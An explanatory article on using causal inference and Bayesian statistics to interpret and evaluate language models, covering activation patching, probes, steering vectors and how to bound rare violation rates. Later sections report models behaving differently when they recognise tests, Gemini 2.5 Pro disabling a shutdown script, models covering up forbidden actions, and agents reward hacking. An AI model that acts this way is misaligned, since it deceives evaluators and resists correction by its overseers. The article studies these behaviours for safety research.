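# Bayesian and causal inference for understanding and controlling language models

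## The ideas from causal inference and Bayesian statistics that the methods use

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with what happens when somebody changes something, such as a drug dose, a tax rate or a word in a question. In Bayesian statistics, a researcher reasons under uncertainty by starting with a stated degree of belief and revising it, by a fixed rule, as evidence arrives. Researchers now apply both to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out why a model produces the output it does and to change that output. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules, so a developer who has every number in the model may still not know why it refused one request and complied with a very similar one.

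### What a language model computes

A language model takes in a text (the prompt) and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability might be on "Paris", with a little on "a" and "the". To produce a longer text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, times the probability of stopping at the end.

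A language model computes the probabilities from the prompt through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this as a(l) = f_l(a(l−1)), where a(0) is the input and the last layer gives the output. The numbers computed in between are called activations, and they change with the prompt. The functions f_l also contain numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Overwriting an activation therefore affects only a single run, unlike editing a weight, which changes the model itself.

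*Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the stages of training that set a model's weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. A trait of the finished model, such as a habit of flattering the user, could come from any of these stages or from two of them together.

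### Causal effects as differences between potential outcomes

Wu and colleagues report that when asked "what is the bird's nest?" with a lowercase w, OpenAI's GPT-4o described the National Stadium in Beijing, nicknamed the Bird's Nest. When the w was capitalized, it described the nest that birds build. Did the capital letter cause the difference?

To make such a question exact, statisticians use potential outcomes, a framework that goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923. Call the thing that might change A (here, the case of the first letter) and the result Y (here, 1 if the answer is about the stadium and 0 if not). Y(a) is the result that would follow if somebody set A to the value a, and Y(a′) is the result that would follow from the value a′. The effect of a, compared with a′, is

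Y(a) − Y(a′).

A causal effect compares two outcomes for the same case at the same moment, and only one of them ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A ten-year-old who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one, so nobody can observe the new course's effect on that child. Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The claim that a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text) caused a refusal is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative, whether a different system prompt or none at all.

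The individual effect is this difference for a single case, such as the capital letter switching the answer on the bird's-nest question. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where 1 means making the change and 0 means leaving it out. For example, capitalising the first letter might raise accuracy by half a percentage point across 10,000 questions. Holland warned that an average can be a poor guide to any one case. If an instruction to think carefully corrects 100 of a model's answers and makes 100 others wrong, its average effect on accuracy is zero even though it changed 200 answers.

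A researcher can estimate the averages E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)] from different cases, without needing both outcomes for the same case. But comparing the two groups can mislead, depending on how each case came to be in its group. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that passes each user's query to one of several models. If the router has been sending the harder queries to the larger model, that model's record will make it look worse than it is.

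| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard queries solved | 480 of 800 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Easy queries solved | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| All queries solved | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The larger model is more accurate on both hard and easy queries, yet its overall accuracy is 13 points lower. Difficulty is a confounder because it influences both which model gets the query and whether the answer is right. To correct for this, we compare the models within each level of difficulty and average the results, weighting each level by its share of all queries, which is half in this case. The larger model then scores 77.5% and the smaller one 65%, an advantage of 12.5 points. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) set out the assumptions behind this calculation in *Causal Inference*. Each model must have received some queries of each kind, and there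 must be no other confounder once difficulty is accounted for. We cannot confirm the second assumption from the logs. Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and the other information in a router's logs are enough to account for all confounding.

Randomisation prevents confounding. If a coin toss decides which model gets each query, the choice doesn't depend on the query's difficulty or on any other property of the query, including those nobody recorded. The simple difference between the two models' success rates then estimates the average effect.

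A piece of notation keeps the two situations apart. P(Y | A = a) is the probability of Y among cases where A happened to equal a. P(Y | do(A = a)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is its probability when somebody has set A to a. Joshi and colleagues apply this to refusals. Suppose a certain pattern of activations in a middle layer predicts very well whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode something else, for instance that the request mentions weapons, which produces both the pattern and, by a separate route, the refusal. In that case P(refusal | pattern) is high, but writing the pattern into the model by hand, do(pattern), would leave the refusal rate where it was. (Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with its three rungs of association, intervention and counterfactual, starts from this distinction.)

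Formally, do(A = a) replaces the equation that normally determines A with the constant a and leaves all the other equations unchanged. The assumption that the other equations stay unchanged is a strong one in medicine because, as Wang and colleagues point out, giving a patient a treatment may change how the patient behaves. In a language model, it nearly describes the procedure itself, since a program overwrites some activations and the remaining layers run as they always do.

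### Bayes' rule and hierarchical models

Causal inference settles which quantity a study is after. It leaves open how sure anyone should be of the answer, and this is where Bayesian statistics comes in. Its central rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, both taken before the evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival.

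An evaluator might suspect that a test question leaked into a model's training data, in which case a right answer would prove little. If one in five questions of this type has leaked, the prior odds are 1 to 4. The evaluator gives the model the first half of the question, and the model completes the second half word for word. If that happens with 60% of leaked questions and 5% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 12. The posterior odds are then 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, so the probability of a leak has risen from 20% to 75%. Many researchers work with log odds because logarithms turn the multiplication into addition (−1.4 + 2.5 = 1.1), so each independent piece of evidence adds its own amount. Running the same half-question through the same model ten more times adds much less than ten independent pieces of evidence would.

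The rule also applies when the unknown is a number. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses it to estimate a model's success rate from a few attempts, starting either from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally probable, or from earlier evidence about the model. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If a model fails all three of its attempts, the estimate is therefore 20%, while the observed success rate is zero. With so few attempts, 20% is the more sensible estimate, but it depends a good deal on the prior's assumption that success rates near 90% were as likely as rates near 10%.

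A better prior is often available, because the question is one of many. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a task made up of 100 different questions. A hierarchical model treats the questions' success rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from the data at the same time as the individual rates. Pooling all the attempts would ignore differences in difficulty between the questions, and estimating each rate separately would waste the knowledge that the same language model is working on related problems.

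In a simple version of such a model, the estimate for a question is a weighted average of the question's own success rate, with weight n/(n + k), and the group's mean. Here n is the number of attempts at the question, and k is large when the questions differ little from one another. If the group mean is 70% and k is 10, a question that the language model has failed in both of two attempts has a raw rate of 0% and a hierarchical estimate of 58%. A question with 20 successes in 100 attempts has a raw rate of 20% and an estimate of 25%.

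The pull towards the group is strong after two failures in a row because they are quite likely to be bad luck on a question of ordinary difficulty. It is slight after eighty failures in a hundred because bad luck is a much less likely explanation. More generally, the most extreme results in a noisy set tend to be the ones most affected by luck, and the pull corrects for this.

The correction depends on how the items are grouped. If someone groups one question about a rare and dangerous skill with 99 trivia questions, pooling will pull its estimate towards theirs. Pilditch also warns that when samples are small or success rates are close to 0% or 100%, this pull can produce intervals that contain the true value less often than they should. Researchers can check whether pooling helps by comparing how well models predict observations they have not used. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on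 Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which analyses a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology, made this comparison between models that treated each of five tasks separately and hierarchical ones, and chose a hierarchical model. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the hierarchical structure give biased estimates of performance and can suggest spurious differences between models.

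### Language models as experimental subjects

Holland described two ways around the fundamental problem. The statistical solution is to estimate an average effect instead of individual effects. The scientific solution is to argue that two observations are so alike that the outcome of one can stand in for the unobserved outcome of the other. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off and concludes that it controls the light assumes that the bulb would respond the same way a few seconds later, and that the first flick had no lasting effect. Laboratory scientists make a similar assumption about two carefully prepared samples. The argument rarely works with people. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, allows that identical twins might reveal an individual effect, provided that only the treatment makes their outcomes differ.

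A language model can be copied exactly, as many times as needed. Its weights do not change while it answers, so an experimenter can run a prompt, start afresh, and run it again with one word changed, without the first run affecting the second. Anyone with the weights can also examine and change what happens inside the model. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages this gives researchers who study artificial networks over those who study brains. They can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, return to the same neurons later, switch some of them off or set them to chosen values, and work on exactly the same network as a colleague elsewhere. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, depends on all of this. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) adds that many such interventions are precise and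 reversible in a model but would be impossible or unethical in human subjects.

The advantage has limits, the most familiar being randomness. Software draws each token at random, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Answers can vary even when the "temperature" is set to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was run 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model from the Qwen family. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. The texts differed because a server handles requests from several users at once. The number of requests affects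 the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and because of rounding, the order affects the sum. This is an example of what statisticians call interference, where the outcome for one case depends on what happens to others. Their usual example is vaccination. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

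Because tokens are drawn at random, one answer to each spelling of the bird's-nest question cannot show that the capital letter had any effect. The usual method is to run each spelling many times and compare how often the stadium comes up. Ravfogel and colleagues try to work out what a particular text would have been if the model had been different. They describe drawing a token as adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and picking the highest total. They then change the model and reuse the same random numbers. But other ways of drawing tokens give exactly the same probabilities and different counterfactual texts, so the result depends partly on a convention that no data can test.

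Edits to a text have a different weakness in that they seldom change only one thing. Replacing "my husband" with "my wife" in a medical question changes the patient's sex, but it also changes which illnesses are likely, so a different answer may be medically appropriate. Broader instructions are worse. "Make the prompt more polite" could mean adding "please", lengthening the greeting or softening a verb, and these edits may have different effects. Potential outcomes require a single well-defined treatment, and Wang and colleagues cite the effect of obesity on heart disease as a classic case where there is none. Changing the model's internals does not guarantee an isolated change either. Ravfogel and colleagues examined common techniques for altering models and found that changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions.

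Researchers mostly lose the ability to experiment when they study a large model's training, and usually have only one training run to examine. The direct way to learn what one source of text contributed to a model is to train the model again without it. Frauen and colleagues note that full retraining for every data mixture under consideration is often infeasible, so developers rely on rules of thumb and small-scale trials.

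### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

Work on language models uses the word "Bayesian" in three senses that are easy to confuse. In Pilditch's paper, it describes the analyst's statistics, in which probabilities express the researcher's beliefs about an unknown success rate. The same calculation would work for coin tosses or seed germination, so using it implies nothing about how the model works.

People who call a model itself Bayesian usually mean that its output probabilities change roughly as Bayes' rule would change them when more examples are added to the prompt. This is a claim about behaviour, and it may be false. The same idea underlies treating in-context learning (a change in behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights) as a kind of inference. Even where the claim is true, it does not show that the model contains anything like a prior or carries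 out the rule step by step.

Work on control uses Bayes' rule to define a goal. The prior is the model's own distribution over answers, a requirement takes the place of the likelihood, and the posterior is the target distribution, from which the answers should come. Suppose a model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first contains somebody's private phone number. If the requirement is that no answer may contain such a number, the target probabilities are 0%, 60% and 40%. This calculation adds no knowledge about the world, and no observation could refute the target, though it may be a poor choice and a sampling method may fail to match it.

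Evidence that one of these senses applies is not evidence that another does. A trustworthy interval around a model's success rate does not show that the model responds sensibly to evidence. A model whose predictions depart greatly from Bayes' rule can still supply the prior for a well-defined target. An analyst can also use Bayesian statistics to conclude that a model's predictions do not follow Bayes' rule.

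## Stating a causal claim about a model so that evidence can test it

Researchers ask questions such as "where does the model decide to refuse?" or "is this the honesty feature?" No experiment can answer these questions as worded, because they don't specify what would show an answer to be wrong. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the estimand, the kind of intervention relevant to it, and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart before choosing a method.

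### Estimands and rival explanations

An estimand is the quantity that, if known exactly, would answer the question. Suppose a developer has logs of 1,000 requests, and a pattern of activations appears in a middle layer on 500 of them. The model refuses 480 of those 500 and only 20 of the others. If the question is whether the pattern predicts refusal, the estimand is the difference between the two refusal rates, 96% and 4%, which the developer can compute from the logs. To ask whether the pattern causes refusal, the developer needs a different estimand: how much the refusal rate on the other 500 requests would rise if the pattern were written into the model while it processed them.

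The logs do not determine that second quantity. If the pattern triggers refusals, the rate would rise to about 96%. If the pattern and the refusal only share a cause, such as a mention of weapons in the request, the rate would stay at 4%. Both explanations predict the same logs, so they belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. An estimand is identifiable when it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class. The estimand here is not identifiable from the logs, because it is a rise of 92 percentage points under one hypothesis and zero under the other.

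More logs would not help distinguish the two hypotheses. Both give every possible log the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds however many requests are logged. Writing the pattern into the model does distinguish them. If refusals then rise from 4% to 70%, the weapons explanation is incomplete. Other explanations remain possible. The edit might make the model decline everything, which a run on harmless requests would reveal, and a quite different edit might raise refusals just as much.

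### Pearl's ladder applied to refusals

Pearl's ladder sorts causal questions by the evidence needed to answer them. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with examples about refusal, including a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

| Rung | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | A classifier can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses that information, or computes refusal there |
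| Intervention | Overwriting the layer's activations changes the refusal rate | The edit changes refusals under the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the edit works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got a harmful answer, a certain edit would have produced a refusal | The edit would have worked in that case | Whether it would work on any other prompt |

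Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on a higher one. An edit that raises refusals from 20 to 350 in 500 requests has a large average effect, but it may have failed on the prompt an investigator cares about. The answer to the counterfactual question about that prompt, x₀, is y_{h←h′}(x₀), the output the model would have given if its activations h had been h′.

To answer a counterfactual question with Pearl's procedure, an analyst first uses the observations to infer any unrecorded factors behind the outcome, then changes the variable of interest, and finally computes the new outcome with those factors unchanged. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have produced if layer 5 had held its activations for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching performs only the second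 step and lacks the structural model that the other two require. They therefore classify most patching results as interventional, even when researchers describe them as counterfactuals.

This objection looks too strict for a single next token. The prompt and the weights fix the probabilities, so there is nothing unrecorded to infer except rounding, and a second run with the Colosseum activations gives the counterfactual probabilities directly. The objection is stronger for a long sampled answer, where the result depends on how the analyst reuses the random draws. It is also stronger for claims about a concept such as "location", because nobody has the equations that connect the concept to the activations. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in these models.

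### Claims that outrun the evidence

The most familiar overclaim is to infer from a probe's accuracy that a model uses the information the probe detects. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe on layer 12 tells positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy on fresh text, information about sentiment is present at layer 12. The model may still not use that information, since the probe could be picking up a by-product of something the model computes for another purpose. Jin and Harrasse add in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that activations have so many dimensions that a straight boundary can often separate even randomly labelled examples.

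Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that a feature can be active on a prompt without affecting the model's answer. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and examined its features, which are components that a second network extracts from the model's activations. Two features seemed to represent "green". Both were active on the same word of the prompt, sat in similar layers and responded to similar texts. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second changed nothing. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code of green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A claim that a model uses a feature therefore needs to specify the prompts it covers.

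To test whether a careful reader could have guessed which feature mattered, Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by likely effect on a given prompt. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the feature's connections to later features and the words it promotes. This small test gives little support for inferring a feature's effect from the texts that activate it.

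Interventions also lead to overclaims. Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and either one is enough to trigger a refusal. Copying A's activation from a refused request into a run where the model complied produces a refusal, so A is sufficient. Copying A's activation from the compliant run into the refused one changes nothing, because B still triggers the refusal, so A is not necessary. If refusal instead needs both A and B, copying A into the compliant run does nothing, and copying it into the refused run ends the refusal. Copying into the compliant run therefore tests only whether A is sufficient, and copying into the refused run tests only whether it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues endorse the advice of Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) to do both. Even together, these tests don't show that A belongs to the only circuit for refusal, since other sets of parts may produce the same effect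 and a search may return a different set if it starts from a different point.

People can make a similar mistake with a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. If refusals increase as someone adds more of the vector, the vector can be used to control refusals. Claiming that the model represents refusal along this direction goes further, because it implies that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it. The vector could also mix several concepts. If the honest texts behind an "honesty" vector all happen to be formal, "formality" describes it equally well, and telling the two labels apart requires texts that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest. Joshi and colleagues would want the vector to work on new kinds of text, affect little else, and combine predictably with other edits before calling it the model's own variable.

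### How often published claims go too far

To estimate how common this is, Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, extracted each claim and rated the rung of its method and the rung of its wording. For methods, observation such as probing was rung 1, interventions such as patching and steering were rung 2, and tests of necessity or uniqueness were rung 3. For wording, "predicts" was rung 1, "mediates" was rung 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" was rung 3. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

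After excluding one claim that rested on conceptual analysis, 99 of the remaining 185 claims had a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung in 76 cases, typically because the paper described a patching result as a mechanism. It was two rungs in the other 23, typically because the paper used a probe result to say what the model "encodes". Gaps were about as common in abstracts as in the rest of the papers (53.3% against 52.9%), so lack of space does not explain them. Papers that searched for circuits had the highest average rate of gaps, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

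These figures depend heavily on which model rates the claims. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, re-rated all the claims from identical instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% this time. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung but only 0.56 for the claim's. For the models' confidence in their ratings, it was 0.11, close to chance. That weakens another of the audit's findings, that Opus 4.5's confidence fell from 4.9 out of 5 with no gap to 4.0 with a gap of two rungs, because the pattern may be peculiar to that model.

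The scoring rules are also open to dispute. The audit's codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Someone who trains a probe and writes that a model encodes sentiment therefore overclaims by two rungs under the codebook but not at all under the checklist. Hedges did not change the rating, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When the team dropped the 12 gaps that came only from conventional verbs or the word "the", the rate fell to 47%. They present the audit as a measure of how a reader could misunderstand the papers, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The audit shows that strong wording is common, but the raters disagreed too much for it to give a precise rate.

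### Whether usefulness is enough

Many interpretability researchers think a method should be judged by whether it solves problems, whatever its theoretical basis. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues argued for this view in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They advise researchers to pick a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that tracks it (a proxy task), try the simplest methods first and keep whatever works. They see complete reverse-engineering of a model as still far out of reach. One obstacle they mention is self-repair: when an experimenter disables one part of a model, other parts compensate, so the results of causal experiments are unclear.

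Their leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had built the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood only a small part of what was going on inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, did no better despite years of effort.

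Google DeepMind had learned a similar lesson from its own work. Its team spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, but couldn't say how useful a smaller error was. They learned more from a practical test, which exposed a weakness without any theorem about identifiability. They had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part the classifiers did not.

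Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, and now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents need explaining before a complete theory is available. Reading what a model writes is also becoming less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

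*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed at Anthropic. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Nothing in this training explicitly rewards a description for being faithful, so the tool is hard to justify except by testing its results. AI agents that had the tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and the researchers supported their case studies with independent methods.

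Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task means little unless it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real problem. Google DeepMind acknowledges this risk and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

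The Sonnet audit is a good test of this reply because its result is useful only if a particular causal claim is true. The auditors wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test, and they measured its behaviour with the vector subtracted. If the subtraction removed only the suspicion, 8% estimates the misalignment rate they wanted to know. If it also disrupted the model's good conduct in general, the edit itself produced some of the 8%, and the original 0% may have been nearer the truth. The misalignment rate would rise in both cases, so the rise alone doesn't distinguish them. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

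*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This test could have counted against their explanation, and the result shows that the unclear priority mattered. The result is also consistent with the model having some tendency to resist shutdown but obeying a firm enough order.

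The reply is weaker on prediction. Joshi and colleagues write that identifiability makes failures like that of the sparse-autoencoder classifiers predictable, but they offer this diagnosis after the event. They also list as an open question whether the theory can be used to predict which prompts an edit will generalize to. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. A method that provably recovers individual concepts needs examples in which those concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers a blend of the two. When other data are available, testing the method on them is usually faster than proving that it should work, and Google DeepMind recommends doing so regularly.

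That option is unavailable when the target is a future model, or a deception that nobody can reliably confirm. Researchers can then be confident that a method will carry over only if they know why it works, which means ruling out rival explanations like the detector of confessions. The shift to practical work may make the hardest causal questions more pressing. The investigations that Lindsey describes often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context drove the decision. These questions are on the top rung of the ladder because they are about one run of one model.

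## Estimating how often a model does something

A researcher needs to know how often a model cheats before asking why. The effect of an intervention is usually a difference between two rates, so errors in the estimated rates carry over to the estimated effect. The estimand is the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs, over a stated population of tasks. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start.

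### No violations in 200 runs

Suppose a developer gives an agent 200 tasks, drawn independently from the work it will do for customers, and finds no violations of the rules. The textbook 95% interval for a rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of runs. With p̂ = 0 the interval runs from zero to zero, as if 200 runs had proved that the agent never breaks a rule. Yet an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would get through 200 runs without a violation 37% of the time.

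Bayes' rule gives a more sensible answer. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds x after n clean runs is (1 − x)^(n+1). With n = 200, setting this equal to 0.05 gives x = 1.5%, so the developer can be 95% sure that the rate is below 1.5%. The uniform prior has little effect on this bound, since a non-Bayesian who asks which rate would produce 200 clean runs only 5% of the time also gets 1.5%. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, lowers the bound to about 1.0%.

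If no violations appear in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would still commit about 100 violations a day.

The textbook confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that such intervals work on benchmarks with thousands of examples but are usually far too narrow on small, specialised ones. They advise against using these intervals with fewer than a few hundred examples and provide a software library of Bayesian replacements.

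Even that threshold is too lenient for rare behaviour, because the approximation depends on how many violations turn up, and a large number of runs may still produce none. If the true rate is 0.5%, the textbook interval from 200 runs contains it only about 63% of the time. In the other 37%, there are no violations and the interval collapses to zero. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this happens in 61% of evaluations with 5,000 runs.

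### Runs that share a scenario

Evaluators seldom write 200 separate tasks. More often they write 20 scenarios and run each ten times. If an agent behaves well in one run of a scenario, it will probably behave well in the next, so the second run adds less information than a run of a new scenario would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs they are worth. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and 200 runs are worth about 36.

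| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | Independent runs that 200 runs are worth | 95% upper bound after no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.034 | 153 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 7.8% |
| 0.74 | 26 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.3% |

Running the same scenarios again adds little information. With ρ = 0.5, 20 scenarios give at most as much information as 40 independent runs, even if the developer runs each scenario a thousand times. Using 200 scenarios with one run each would bring the bound back to 1.5% without increasing the original number of runs.

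The discussion above applies to the rate across scenarios in general. If the developer only wants the average rate on these 20 scenarios, repeated runs are independent evidence about it and the 1.5% bound holds. An evaluation report should therefore state which rate it estimates.

Two of the correlations in the table come from real benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many near-copies. Qiu measured how much a small open model's score varied across repeated draws of 100 problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems all came from different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals calculated without accounting for the templates were about equally wide in both cases, so the share containing the true score fell from 99% to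 51%. The correlation within a template was about 0.74.

On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the median correlation within a repository was only 0.034. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Both benchmarks measure ability, and the correlation for cheating could be quite different.

A developer who has seen no violations can't estimate ρ from the results, because every run came out the same. The usual method for clustered data is to resample whole scenarios and measure how much the average varies, but this also fails when there are few scenarios. In Qiu's tests, intervals made this way contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never when all 40 programming tasks came from one repository.

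Estimating ρ from other data worked much better. Qiu used either separate maths questions or ten other systems' results on the same programming tasks, and widened the ordinary intervals to match. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A developer could likewise estimate ρ from earlier models that did break rules in the same scenarios. But ρ on the programming tasks ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems, so the value for a typical model may not suit a new one.

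### A hierarchical model of an evaluation

The design effect treats every scenario alike and handles one level of grouping. Safety evaluations often have more, with runs inside scenarios, scenarios inside domains such as coding or finance, and several models facing the same set. HiBayES, a framework that Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, fits hierarchical models to evaluations with this structure, including ones with very little data. A model of this kind might be

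log odds of a violation = a_model + b_domain + c_scenario + e_(model, scenario).

The first term is the language model's general tendency to break rules. The second and third account for domains and scenarios in which every model is more likely to break them, and the last accounts for one model being unusually likely to break them in a particular scenario. The last three terms come from normal distributions centred on zero, and the analyst estimates how widely each varies.

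If we compare two models on the same scenarios, b and c are the same for both and cancel out of the difference. The interaction e does not cancel, and the more it varies, the less a result on these scenarios tells us about new ones. If one model's whole disadvantage comes from a single scenario, the estimated variation in e will be large, and so will the uncertainty about which model is worse in general.

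The log odds scale can mislead, though. Suppose a model's violation rate in a typical scenario is 1.8% (log odds of −4), and the log odds vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 2. The average rate over all scenarios is then about 7%, because a few scenarios with high violation rates contribute most of the violations. A developer who reports 1.8% when customers will experience 7% understates the problem by a factor of nearly four.

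The levels also need to be chosen carefully. Qiu grouped another set of maths problems, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty, and the design-effect formula predicted the extra variation in scores quite well. But that variation came from differences in the mix of subjects and difficulties between draws, and it disappeared once Qiu held the mix fixed. Differences between domains therefore widen the uncertainty only if other domains could have been drawn.

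Repeated measurements of the same people need the same treatment. In *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, each participant tried every system several times and each expert rated every system several times. The researchers used Bayesian hierarchical regressions to avoid the overconfidence that comes from treating repeated measurements as independent. However, these models can't make up for having too few scenarios. With only two or three, the estimate of how much results vary between scenarios comes mostly from the prior.

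### What 25 scenarios can show about cheating

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without doing the task properly. The benchmark scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have 4.1%.

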